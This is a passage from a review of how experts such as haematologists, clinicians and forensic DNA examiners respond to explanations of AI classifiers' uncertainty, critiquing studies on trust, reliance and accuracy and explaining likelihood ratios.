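The result suggests caution with attribution maps, which can give every pixel its own share of the uncertainty. A haematologist looking at a map of one nucleus may think she has investigated the uncertainty when she has only seen which parts of the image contributed to the network's score. A system could start with one line, such as "unsure between two types, mainly because of the nucleus", and show the map on request, though no experiment discussed here has tested that design.

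### Before or after the person's own judgement

An expert can see the model's output immediately or only after recording her own opinion. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They first answered alone, then saw the model's answer and could revise theirs, and finally saw an explanation and could revise again.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
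|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The model's answer improved people's accuracy, but their confidence rose only when they also saw the explanation, which did not make them any more accurate. If the researchers had measured only confidence, they would have credited the explanation with a benefit that came from the answer.

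People also held on to their first opinions. The researchers had told them the model was right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right only about 50% of the time. For each extra point of initial confidence, the odds that a person would switch to the model's answer when it disagreed with theirs were 42% lower. This is sensible if confident people are usually right, but with an accuracy of 37%, many of them were wrong.

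The experiment had no group that saw the model's answer first, so it doesn't show which order is better. In the separate puzzle experiment, where people saw the answer immediately, their accuracy came close to the model's 60%. That might mean committing to an answer makes people less willing to change it, but the puzzles and the model's accuracy were different.

Whether experts should record an opinion before seeing the classifier's output probably depends on who is more likely to be right. Someone who knows less than the model does worse by sticking to a first guess. A haematologist's independent reading is valuable, particularly when the classifier is uncertain because it has seen few similar cells. Recording her opinion first preserves that reading and lets the laboratory measure how often seeing the output improves or worsens it. This takes extra time on every cell, so a laboratory might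 ask for it only when the decision is unsettled.

The order in which people see displays can also affect their ratings. In the study of latent-space maps, people who used the interactive map first gave the fixed map lower trust scores than those who started with the fixed one. Each group had only eight people, but the result suggests that scores on a trust questionnaire depend partly on what people have just been using.

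### What may carry over to specialists

Experts probably also have difficulty reading displays of uncertainty. Rollwagen and colleagues gave forecasts of staffing needs to 16 nurses and shift planners at a hospital, most of whom planned shifts as part of their job. Shaded bands were wider where the forecast was less certain, and a button opened an explanation of them. Asked which days were most or least uncertain, participants had average scores from 0.28 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect. The bands also lowered their confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. These were forecasts of quantities over time, so a probability for a single cell may be easier to read.

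Like lay people, experts may tend to follow confident errors, since the score alone doesn't show when the model is wrong. But experts can also draw on their own knowledge of the case. The lay participants judging medical questions had to rely on the model or search the web, while someone who knew the subject could have rejected a wrong answer at once.

Experts' domain knowledge makes it harder to apply the results on explanations to them. A student may learn from a CLUE that prior convictions affect the model's uncertainty, while a haematologist may see from a similar picture that a feature she knows to be irrelevant is making the network uncertain, and overrule it. She may also find a medical reason for a region that the network highlighted by accident, which a lay person would be less able to do.

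The models in these experiments were also wrong unusually often. The income model was wrong on 20% of the profiles, the language model on 40% of the logic questions, and the medical answers on 50%. Frequent errors give researchers enough mistakes to study and keep participants alert. In the income and object-naming experiments, participants also saw the right answer after every decision, so they could learn when to trust the model. By contrast, a haematologist who finds a classifier right on 98 cells out of 100 has less reason to keep checking, and she may never learn that she accepted a wrong label.

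## Clinicians using uncertainty explanations

Researchers have to test uncertainty explanations on experts such as haematologists, who know things about blood cells that students and crowd workers do not. The most direct test so far is Wang and colleagues' user study with egRUE, the reconstruction error weighted by importance. Five medical experts each judged nine images of blood cells, first with only the uncertainty score and then with a map of the pixels that contributed to it. They also gave reasons for any change in their confidence.

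### Five experts and nine blood cells

Wang and colleagues chose three images of each of three types.

| | Low uncertainty score | High uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 3 images | No images |
| Wrong label | 3 images | 3 images |

When shown only the score, the experts agreed with wrong labels in 12 of 30 responses (40%). If the responses were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 25% and 58%, but each expert gave six of them, so the range is wider.

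After seeing the map, the experts tended to become more confident in correct labels and less confident in wrong labels with high scores. The results for wrong labels with low scores were mixed. Confidence rose in four of those 15 responses, and each time the expert's reason was that the map matched their own sources of uncertainty.

Wang and colleagues offer this reason as context for the mixed result, but it may be the most worrying finding in the study. Suppose the network labels an immature granulocyte as a mature neutrophil, with a low score that gives no warning of the error, and its map marks the nucleus. A haematologist who was also unsure about the nucleus may conclude that the network examines cells much as she does, and so trust its label more. But the map matches her judgement only about which part of the cell is hard to read, which is a good reason to look at the nucleus again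 but not to favour "neutrophil".

The empty cell in the table is a serious gap. Every label with a high uncertainty score in the study was wrong, so an expert who lost confidence whenever she saw a high score and a map of doubtful pixels would have done perfectly on those images. In a laboratory, many labels with high scores are right. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 cells, 900 of them correctly, and gives high scores to 70 of the 100 wrong labels and 90 of the 900 right ones. If the maps led her to reject all 160 labels with high scores, she would reject 90 right ones, and the maps would do more harm than good. This study could not have detected that harm.

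The study also had no control group. People who look at a cell a second time may change their minds without any map, and asking participants whether the map had influenced them may have encouraged them to report an effect. Giving a second group a map of randomly chosen pixels would have shown how much of the change came from the content of the explanation.

Settling the question would require a much larger trial. Suppose explanations reduced agreement with wrong labels from 40% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 350 responses to wrong labels in each of two groups. With six wrong labels per expert, each group would need nearly 60 experts, and more in practice because one person's answers tend to be similar.

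### Explained probabilities and 257 medical students

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment and measured decisions instead of reported changes in confidence. They paid 257 medical students in Wuhan to choose drugs for patients described in short exam questions. Each student answered 15 five-option questions, giving 3,855 decisions.

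For each question, the students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. GPT-4o had answered 73.4% of the question bank correctly, and the students had scored 61.7% on ten earlier questions without help. The study randomly assigned each student to one of four groups, which differed in whether the advice was a single drug or the model's top two drugs with probabilities, and in whether it included a written explanation.

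The payment for each set of probabilities was

payment in yuan = 2 − sum of (stated probability − outcome)² over the five drugs

where the outcome is 1 for the correct drug and 0 for the others. A student who put 70% on one drug and 30% on another earned 2 − (0.3² + 0.3²) = 1.82 yuan if the first was correct, and 2 − (0.7² + 0.7²) = 1.02 if the second was. Under this rule, people earn the most on average by stating what they really believe.

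The explanations that came with probabilities were close to uncertainty explanations because they discussed both candidate drugs. In one example, a man with a previous heart attack had very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. GPT-4o gave 70% to atorvastatin and 30% to fenofibrate. According to its explanation, fenofibrate is particularly effective against severely raised triglycerides but weaker against LDL cholesterol, which was also above its target. A reader could see which two considerations conflicted, though the explanation then gave reasons to choose atorvastatin.

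The table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct drug after seeing the advice.

| Advice | Right advice, no explanation | Right advice, explained | Wrong advice, no explanation | Wrong advice, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single drug | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

Across both formats, explanations added 6.3 points when GPT-4o's advice was right and subtracted 4.9 points when it was wrong. Because the advice was usually right, the overall gain was 3.3 points.

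Khanna and colleagues expected probabilities to protect students from wrong advice. Without explanations, students gave the correct drug more weight when they saw probabilities (18.2%) than when they saw a single drug (10.4%). But adding explanations lowered that weight by 6.6 points for students who saw probabilities, compared with 3.1 points for those who saw a single drug. The researchers conclude that stating uncertainty makes explanations more harmful.

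The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The two losses differ by 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Even with explanations, students who saw probabilities did better when the advice was wrong than those who saw a single drug. The published tables also give two different counts of the wrong recommendations in the probability groups, 516 and 649. A safer reading is that probabilities helped somewhat when the advice was wrong, and that explanations may have removed part of that benefit.

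GPT-4o's probabilities barely distinguished right recommendations from wrong ones. On the half of the questions where it was most confident, it was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% overall. The probability format may have helped mainly because it named a second drug, which was presumably sometimes the correct one. An uncertainty score that separated right recommendations from wrong ones might produce quite different results.

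The effect of an explanation also depended on the student's first answer.

| First choice | Advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations of right advice helped students much more if they had first chosen the wrong drug. For students who had first chosen the right drug, explaining right advice improved accuracy by almost nothing, while explaining wrong advice lowered it by 14.4 points. Explanations would improve this group's average accuracy only if the advice were right in more than 96% of cases. This matters for specialists, whose first answers are right more often. The results also suggest that asking a haematologist to record her own label first does not fully protect her from wrong advice, since all these students had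 recorded a first answer and most still abandoned it when the advice was wrong.

To estimate how much the students relied on the advice, Khanna and colleagues calculated how accurate GPT-4o would have to be to justify each change of mind. Suppose a student gives a drug a probability of 30%, and GPT-4o then recommends it. If GPT-4o is right 73% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other four drugs, the new probability should be

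0.30 × 0.73 / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27 / 4) = 0.82

A student who moves to 85% is acting as though GPT-4o were right about 77% of the time. On average, students who saw explanations acted as though its accuracy were 88% when the advice was right and 79% when it was wrong. Without explanations, the figures were 84% and 76%. Khanna and colleagues describe everything above 73% as over-reliance, but they had told the students only that the accuracy was above 70%, so acting as though it were 76% was not clearly a mistake. The rise from 76% to 79% when wrong advice came with an explanation is better evidence of a problem. Those explanations also made students concentrate their points on fewer drugs, so students became more certain as they became less accurate.

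Khanna and colleagues recommend giving explanations only to less competent doctors, and calculate that this would raise accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 if everyone got them. However, 4.7 points is the gain among the less competent half, and the average gain over all the students is about 2.3 points, less than if everyone got explanations. The same problem seems to affect their other proposal, to give explanations only when the AI is confident. The experiment therefore gives little support for withholding explanations by either rule, if all errors count equally.

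The students learned the correct answer after every question, as in some of the experiments with lay people. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 case study on cancer screening in which Toh and co-workers examined explanations and uncertainty estimates together. That study also involved medical students, but it covered their views on AI that makes decisions, so it relates more to trust than to reliance.

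### Naming the missing evidence

ConfiDx is a group of language models that compare a patient's notes with the formal criteria for a disease. Unlike an attribution, it can point to evidence missing from the patient's record. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, built it by training open models further on hospital notes annotated with the criteria each patient met. ConfiDx has to make a diagnosis, list the evidence for it, decide whether that evidence is sufficient, and name any unsupported criterion.

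In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a patient had acute liver failure. The notes recorded brain swelling, slow blood clotting and symptoms that had lasted less than seven weeks, but not whether the patient had a history of cirrhosis (long-term scarring of the liver), which the criteria for acute liver failure exclude. Before the extra training, the model classified the case as severe metabolic acidosis and the information as sufficient. Afterwards, it classified the case as acute liver failure and flagged insufficient evidence that the patient had no history of cirrhosis. A doctor who read this would know to check old records or ask the family.

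The explanation is useful because it refers to something outside the notes. In the lung cancer example, the oncologist had to make that connection. This need is common. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of American primary care clinics in which 13.6% of consultations had missing clinical information.

However, ConfiDx often fails at this step. On notes from the hospital database used for training, its versions scored between 0.594 and 0.658 out of 1 for recognising uncertainty, but only between 0.214 and 0.245 for explaining it. Training still improved explanations greatly, since the untrained models averaged only 0.017. On notes from a different institution, explanations averaged 0.162. A doctor who relied on the criterion it named could often look for the wrong evidence.

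Zhou and colleagues also compared experts working with and without ConfiDx. Those who used it were 10.7% better at recognising uncertain diagnoses and 26% better at explaining the uncertainty. These results are encouraging because they measure what experts produced rather than how they felt about the system. But recognising that a diagnosis is uncertain is different from getting it right. Experts could also have raised their scores by adopting the system's way of describing uncertainty if the reference answers came from the same criteria as the training data, as they did for the hospital notes.

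A doctor who knows which criterion is missing still has to decide which test to do first. SepsisLab predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and is designed to recommend the laboratory tests that would most reduce the uncertainty in its predictions. In principle, this means calculating how much uncertainty would remain after each possible result of a test, then averaging over the results.

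Zhou and colleagues describe a patient in intensive care with chest pain and breathlessness. The cause could be a heart attack or Takotsubo cardiomyopathy, a heart condition with similar symptoms but different treatment. To show the calculation with invented figures, suppose a model gives a 60% probability to a heart attack and 40% to Takotsubo. The entropy is then 0.97 bits.

| Test | Positive in a heart attack | Positive in Takotsubo | Average entropy afterwards |
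|---|---|---|---|
| Angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries) | 95% | 10% | 0.37 bits |
| Blood test for heart damage | 95% | 90% | 0.96 bits |

A positive angiogram would raise the probability of a heart attack to 93%, and a negative one would lower it to 8%. The blood test detects heart attacks just as often, but it is positive in both conditions, so it hardly helps tell them apart. If the system gave only the uncertainty score, the doctor would have to work this out.

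The test that removes the most entropy is not always the best choice. An angiogram carries risks, and a test has no value for treatment if its result would not change what the doctor does. A recommendation also depends on the model's probabilities, which may be wrong in the very cases where its uncertainty is high. To find out whether such recommendations help, researchers would have to record which tests doctors order and whether their diagnoses improve.

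### Higher trust in the same outlines

Studies that measure only trust can make an uncertainty display look successful without showing that anyone used it well. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to outline areas of infection on spine scans. The researchers ran it repeatedly with Monte Carlo dropout and coloured each pixel by the entropy of the result. The map shows where the outline is doubtful, but not why.

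Nine physicians each reviewed 30 scans with the network's outlines, half with the map and half without. The sessions were at least a week apart.

| Average result | Outline only | Outline and map |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

Duan and colleagues present all three changes as benefits. But the physicians rated the outlines higher when they saw the map, even though the map did not alter the outlines. The researchers had assigned the scans to the two conditions at random and balanced them for the size and position of the infection, so the outlines should have been about equally good in both.

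The set included ten scans with poor outlines, five of them obvious failures. A good uncertainty display should lower trust in those ten scans and raise it in the others. Duan and colleagues report average trust over all the scans, which can't show whether this happened. The map marked the faulty area in four of the five obvious failures, but this doesn't show how the physicians used the map. They did not correct the outlines or decide which ones to reject, so the study did not measure whether their judgement improved.

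The shorter reviews are just as hard to interpret, because saving seven seconds is useful on a good outline, but a physician should probably spend longer on a bad one. Trust also rose most among the residents, from 2.8 to 3.7, compared with 3.5 to 3.9 among the most senior physicians. Duan and colleagues interpret this as a greater benefit for less experienced physicians, but note that there were only three physicians at each level. It could equally be a greater risk, because residents are presumably less able to notice an error that the map doesn't show.

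Duan and colleagues suggest that scans with average uncertainty below a cut-off could go straight to automatic measurement and surgical planning. In their test on 50 patients from other hospitals, about one in ten of the scans below the cut-off had an unreliable outline.

### When clinicians see explanations of predictions

Most experiments with clinicians have tested explanations of a model's predictions rather than of its uncertainty. They still show how experts respond when a system gives them more than an answer, and some also measured accuracy.

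Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The clinicians judged 65 images at each of three stages, first alone, then with a network's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and parts of training images that the network had matched to the new one.

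| Stage | Average error | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 23.5 days | 3.18 |
| With the network's estimate | 15.7 days | 3.33 |
| With the estimate and explanation | 14.3 days | 3.39 |

The estimate clearly helped, but the further improvement with the explanation could be due to chance. Confidence rose significantly with the estimate and again with the explanation. The network's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it every time. They may have been more willing than usual to accept the network's help, because sonographers normally measure the fetus and have no training in judging its age by eye.

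Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance by how far a clinician moved towards the network's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (network's estimate − first estimate)

If a clinician first estimates 180 days, the network estimates 200 and the clinician changes to 193, the weight given to the network's estimate is 13/20 = 0.65. This was the average weight when clinicians saw the network's estimate alone. With explanations it was 0.71, which was not a significant change. Trust did not change significantly either, though the answers shifted slightly towards distrust. The clinicians' average rating of their willingness to use machine learning for this task in their own practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 over the study.

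Individual results varied widely around the averages. One clinician's agreement with the network rose from 49% to 98% with explanations, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, while the others tended to get worse. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Because everyone went through the stages in the same order, practice could account for some of the changes.

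These results make the average effect of explanations on clinicians a less useful measure. A hospital could see no overall change in accuracy while some of its staff improved and others got worse. It could detect this only by testing each person on cases with known answers.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each. One group worked without AI. The other three groups each saw advice from GPT-4 in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

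| Advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for the first listed | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column separate wrong diagnoses with correct explanations from wrong diagnoses with incorrect explanations. Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

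The list of five is the format most relevant to uncertainty because it shows the competing diagnoses, but radiologists followed its first item most often when that item was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so people stop looking for diagnoses that are not on it. The list was also the same length for obvious and difficult cases, whereas a prediction set grows with the uncertainty.

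Better advice probably accounts for much of the radiologists' gain from step-by-step reasoning, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned that way. The wrong answers also came from partly different patients in each group, which affects how plausible they seemed. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning lost its advantage. Accuracy was 96% with the list, 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 90% with the single diagnosis. A regression that adjusted for errors in the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning, so the format may have had some effect of its own.

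Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a 2026 study of skin disease in which primary care clinicians listed possible diagnoses for images of the skin with help from an AI system. Some saw the system's prediction and confidence level. Others saw similar images, a heat map of important regions, or an explanation written by a language model. Clinicians did best with no explanation, and the written explanations improved their accuracy least. Zewe does not give the size of the differences.

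The best condition showed the prediction together with its confidence level. The study is therefore evidence against adding those three kinds of explanation, and it may be evidence for showing an uncertainty score. It did not test explanations of why the confidence was low.

Unlike the medical students in Wuhan, these clinicians usually recognised wrong advice. Orson Xu, the lead author, told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it. That can't be the whole reason, since the students also had a first answer in mind. The clinicians may have known more and so been harder to talk out of their answers, but the tasks and the AI systems also differed. The students' advice was fluent text about drugs, which is probably harder to check from memory than a diagnosis is to check against a photograph.

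### Comparing trust, reliance and accuracy

The table compares the effects of adding an explanation or uncertainty map. For Spitzer and colleagues, it compares the advice formats.

| Study | Participants and design | Trust or confidence | Reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 5 experts, score then explanation, no control group | Rose for right labels and fell for wrong ones with high scores, mixed for wrong ones with low scores | Not measured after the explanation | Not measured after the explanation |
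| Khanna and colleagues | 257 students in four random groups | More confident, even when the advice was wrong | Moved further towards wrong advice | Up 6.3 points with right advice, down 4.9 with wrong |
| Duan and colleagues | 9 physicians, with and without a map | Trust up from 3.2 to 3.8 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 clinicians, three stages in a fixed order | Trust about the same, slightly more confident | No significant change | No significant change |
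| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists in four random groups | Rated all formats about equally helpful | Followed wrong advice most often with a list of five | Highest with step-by-step reasoning, mostly with better advice |
| Skin disease study described by Zewe | Primary care clinicians, several kinds of explanation | Not described | Mostly resisted wrong advice | Highest with prediction and confidence only |

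The two studies that seem most favorable to uncertainty displays, by Wang and by Duan, did not measure whether the experts' final decisions improved. Where researchers did measure accuracy, it and trust often did not change together. The sonographers made much better estimates with the network's help, but explanations did not significantly change their trust or accuracy. The students became more confident while wrong advice made them less accurate.

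A wider review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), found a similar split in 51 studies from five databases in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Attributions such as heat maps more often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but had a less clear effect on their decisions. Several studies linked explanations based on examples or medical concepts to improvements in both.

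This is a reason for caution about methods such as egRUE, whose maps are also attributions. It is slightly more encouraging for methods that show the haematologist similar cells or prototypes, although the ultrasound study used explanations of that kind and found no clear effect. The review covers explanations of AI systems in general, so its findings may not fully apply to explanations of uncertainty. An expert reads a heat map of a prediction to find reasons to accept it, whereas a map of uncertainty should give her reasons to check it.

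Ud Din and colleagues also rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, though they acknowledge that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. By that rule, the blood-cell study with five experts and the spinal tuberculosis study with nine would both be rated high-risk, and the ultrasound study with ten would narrowly avoid it. The larger experiments, with 257 students and 101 radiologists, tested written advice from language models, which readers can dispute in a way they can't dispute a map of a nucleus.

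## Forensic examiners and uncertain classifiers

A haematologist who doubts a classifier's label can often ask for another blood sample, and later tests may show whether she was right. A forensic examiner seldom has either advantage. There may be too little DNA on a knife handle to test twice, and a bullet that hit a wall sideways stays damaged. The verdict isn't a reliable check on her conclusion either, since courts sometimes convict the wrong person. The court makes the final decision, weighing the strength of the evidence she reports with everything else in the case, and a lawyer may challenge each step of her reasoning.

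Explaining the model's uncertainty can therefore rarely help the examiner get a better measurement. It could still help her decide whether to state a finding and how strongly, and prepare her for questions about it.

### From a probability to the strength of evidence

Forensic scientists often express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the findings under one account / probability of the findings under the other

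For two fingerprints, the accounts might be that they come from the same finger or from different people. A ratio of 9 means that the findings are nine times as probable if the prints come from the same finger. It does not mean that there is a 90% chance that they do. That chance also depends on the prior odds, which come from the other evidence in the case:

odds after the findings = likelihood ratio × prior odds

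Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a pair of prints a 90% probability of coming from the same finger, or odds of 9 to 1. Those odds already reflect the ratio of same-finger to different-finger pairs in its training data, so the examiner has to divide them by that ratio to get the likelihood ratio. The table shows the results for three classifiers that all give 90%, in a case where the prior odds are 1 to 99.

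| Same-finger pairs in the training data | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the same finger in this case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 45% |
| 50% | 9 | 8% |
| 90% | 1 | 1% |

With balanced classes, the ratio is 9, and 9 × 1/99 gives odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. If the examiner told the court "90%", she would overstate the probability more than tenfold. In the last row, the classifier's 90% equals the share of matching pairs in its training data, so the comparison provides no evidence either way.

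The conversion also assumes that the different-finger pairs in the training data resemble the pair an examiner would be comparing if someone other than the suspect had left the crime-scene print. If the police found the suspect by searching a database of millions of prints, his print will look more like the crime-scene print than a random stranger's would, even if he did not leave it. A ratio from a classifier trained on random pairs would then be too high.

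An ensemble can show how much the ratio depends on the model. If five networks trained on balanced classes give probabilities from 80% to 95%, the ratios range from 4 to 19, and the probability in this case ranges from 4% to 16%. An examiner who reported only the ratio of 9 would leave out that range.

She might prefer to say simply that the prints come from the same finger. But that is a decision, and it makes sense only if

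likelihood ratio × prior odds > loss from a wrong attribution / loss from a missed one

If a wrong attribution is 100 times as bad as a missed one, a likelihood ratio of 9 would justify an attribution only if the prior odds were above 11 to 1. As Biedermann and Kotsoglou argue in *Scientific imperialism*, neither the prior odds nor the losses are within the expert's domain. The dermatologist in the earlier example could compare a probability with her own threshold for a biopsy, but a forensic examiner has no such threshold.

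Biedermann and Kotsoglou responded to a German group's recommendations for DNA evidence. The group would let an expert say that there is no reasonable doubt about the source when the ratio is above 30 billion. It would also have experts discard some ratios as high as 1 million. Both rules replace a measure of the evidence's strength with a yes or a no, which the measure is meant to avoid.

At a workshop summarised in *Communicating Forensic Findings* (Koch, 2025), the statistician Hal Stern said that likelihood ratios work well for DNA from one person but are hard to calculate for patterns such as fingerprints, and hard for people to understand. Most American examiners of pattern evidence instead report an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. These conclusions are easy to follow, but Stern noted that they convey uncertainty poorly, and he considers the level of uncertainty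 the most important thing to communicate.

Some critics argue that likelihood ratios take over the jury's role and conflict with the presumption of innocence. Sallavaci, in *Algorithms on Trial*, replies that this misunderstands what the ratio measures. The formula supports her reply, since the ratio excludes the prior odds and does not by itself indicate whether the defendant is guilty. A classifier's 90% probability, if not converted to a likelihood ratio, is more open to the criticism because it includes prior odds that nobody in the courtroom chose.

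### How many people left the DNA

The most detailed work on explaining uncertain classifications to forensic examiners comes from the Netherlands Forensic Institute and Delft University of Technology. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in forensics*, Veldhuis, Ariëns and colleagues (2022) studied a model that estimates how many people contributed to a DNA sample.

A forensic DNA profile covers a set of locations in the genome, called loci. Each person has one or two variants, or alleles, at each locus, and alleles appear as peaks on a chart. The simplest way to estimate the number of contributors is to divide the highest number of alleles found at any locus by two and round up. Five alleles at one locus require at least three people. But people can share alleles, and faint ones may not appear at all, so the true number may be higher.

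The number of contributors matters because most programs that calculate likelihood ratios for mixed DNA need it as an input, and it can change the ratio a great deal. The analyst chooses the number, although Sallavaci notes that some programs accept a range. With one of those programs, an examiner could enter a range of three to four instead of choosing one, but only if she knows that the number is uncertain.

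The institute's model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It uses 19 features, including the total number of alleles, the largest number at any locus and peak heights. Veldhuis and colleagues trained it on laboratory profiles with a known number of contributors, from one to five, and on 5,000 simulated profiles. An earlier group had used a single decision tree, which is easier to follow but was more than 10% less accurate than a random forest.

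The model estimates the number of contributors as a decimal, which the program rounds to a whole number. Veldhuis and colleagues suggest that the decimal gives an impression of how certain the estimate is, since 3.1 is close to a whole number and 3.4 is near the boundary between two. This is a crude measure of uncertainty, because if half the trees predicted two contributors and half predicted four, the average would be exactly 3.0 and would look certain. The spread of the trees' predictions would show the disagreement.

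### Counterfactuals that could be real profiles

Veldhuis and colleagues wanted to show what would change the model's answer by using a counterfactual, which here is a similar profile for which the model predicts a different number of contributors. Ordinary methods for generating counterfactuals change features one at a time or combine values from several cases. They can therefore produce a profile that is useless to a DNA expert, such as one with 150 alleles in total and at most 2 at any locus. Each value is normal by itself, but the test kit covers 23 loci, so a profile with at most 2 alleles at each can't have more than 46.

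Their method, Realistic Counterfactuals (ReCo), starts from existing profiles:

1. The examiner chooses another number of contributors, such as two when the model predicted three.
2. The program finds every training profile for which the model predicts that number.
3. It measures how far each one is from the examiner's profile and counts the features that differ. The distance is the average difference across the 19 features, with each difference divided by the range of that feature.
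4. It discards any profile that another beats on one measure without losing on the other. From the rest, it takes the middle one, which balances the two measures.
5. It changes irrelevant features back to their values in the examiner's profile, as long as the model still predicts the chosen number.

In the last step, the program uses Shapley values to divide each prediction among the features. In the table's example, from Veldhuis and colleagues, the program predicts four for the examiner's profile and three for the training profile.

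| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the examiner's profile | 0.300 | −0.200 | 0 |
| Share in the training profile | 0 | −0.150 | −0.001 |
| Change | −0.300 | +0.050 | −0.001 |
| Try changing it back? | No | Yes | Yes |

The prediction fell from four to three, and the change in feature 1 helps explain the fall. Feature 2 pushed the prediction the other way and feature 3 hardly mattered, so the program tries to remove both from the explanation.

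This makes the counterfactual easier to read but mixes values from two profiles, which could bring back impossible combinations. Veldhuis and colleagues checked for these with a realism score. For each changed feature, they found the feature most strongly correlated with it and tested whether that pair of values occurs anywhere in the training data. ReCo did relatively well on realism, distance and the number of changes. A method that changed features at random needed the fewest changes, but its results were much less realistic. Because the score covers only pairs, a combination of three or more values could still be impossible.

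### Seven DNA experts and two profiles

The examiner sees the Shapley values and the counterfactual in one display. On the left, blue and red bars show which features raised or lowered the prediction relative to the average of about three. On the right, grey bars show each feature's value, and arrows show how those values would have to change for the prediction to reach the number she chose.

Veldhuis and colleagues tried the display on two profiles, each from three people. For the first, the model predicted 3.22 contributors, which rounds to the correct answer of three. Changing the prediction to two would have required lowering six features, several of them by a lot. For the second, the model wrongly predicted four, and lowering the total number of alleles from 98 to 96 was enough to change the prediction to three.

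Eight DNA experts who used such a model in casework took part, and the researchers excluded one who failed a test on the instructions. The experts answered two questions about each profile:

- Which numbers of contributors are you considering?
- Do you think the prediction is correct?

Participants answered three times, first after seeing only the prediction, then after a standard explanation, and finally after the combined display. The standard explanation was a chart of Shapley values for the correct prediction and a table with a counterfactual for the wrong one.

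For the correct prediction, four of the seven experts noted how much would have to change to reach two contributors, and stopped considering that number. For the wrong prediction, the table did not change anyone's view of whether the model was right. After the display, two experts trusted the prediction less. Five wrote that they had begun to doubt it, though some of them kept their answers. They said no DNA expert would decide differently because of two alleles out of 98, and one pointed out that two of the peaks could be artefacts.

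That remark is the best evidence in the study that an explanation can help. The expert knew something the model did not take into account, and the counterfactual showed the expert where it mattered. Five of the seven also preferred the display to the two standard explanations on ease of use, appeal and completeness.

The design makes it hard to tell how much the display itself contributed. The experts always saw it last, after more time with the profile. They also did not see the feature values until the first explanation, and two of them became more confident because of those values, not the Shapley chart. The study used one correct prediction and one incorrect one, both chosen to suit its purpose, so it can't show how often a small change would make experts doubt a correct answer.

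The display also generally led experts to consider fewer possible values for the number of contributors. Veldhuis and colleagues count this as greater trust, but it is an improvement only if the true number is still among the values the experts consider. The researchers left accuracy out of the study because the experts were new to such explanations and some of the features were hard to understand.

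ReCo explains the model's prediction rather than its uncertainty. It searches for the nearest profile with a different answer, whereas the CLUE search described earlier looks for a similar case with less uncertainty. ReCo's profile still shows how close the model was to giving a different answer, and the experts responded to that.

The distance can mislead in both directions, though. If the training data contain few profiles like the examiner's, the nearest one with a different answer may be far away even when the model is close to changing its prediction. Veldhuis and colleagues also warn that a model can be certain and wrong. A long list of arrows therefore supports the prediction less strongly than a short list counts against it.

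### Small peaks

In the misclassified profile, the number of contributors depended on whether two peaks were real. Before anyone counts alleles, an analyst or a program has to decide which peaks come from DNA and which are artefacts. Büthker (2026) developed a neural network for this task in *Peaks on Trial*, a Delft thesis with a mentor at the institute. On profiles with known answers, the network scored 0.934 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed and falsely reported alleles, compared with 0.923 for an earlier network.

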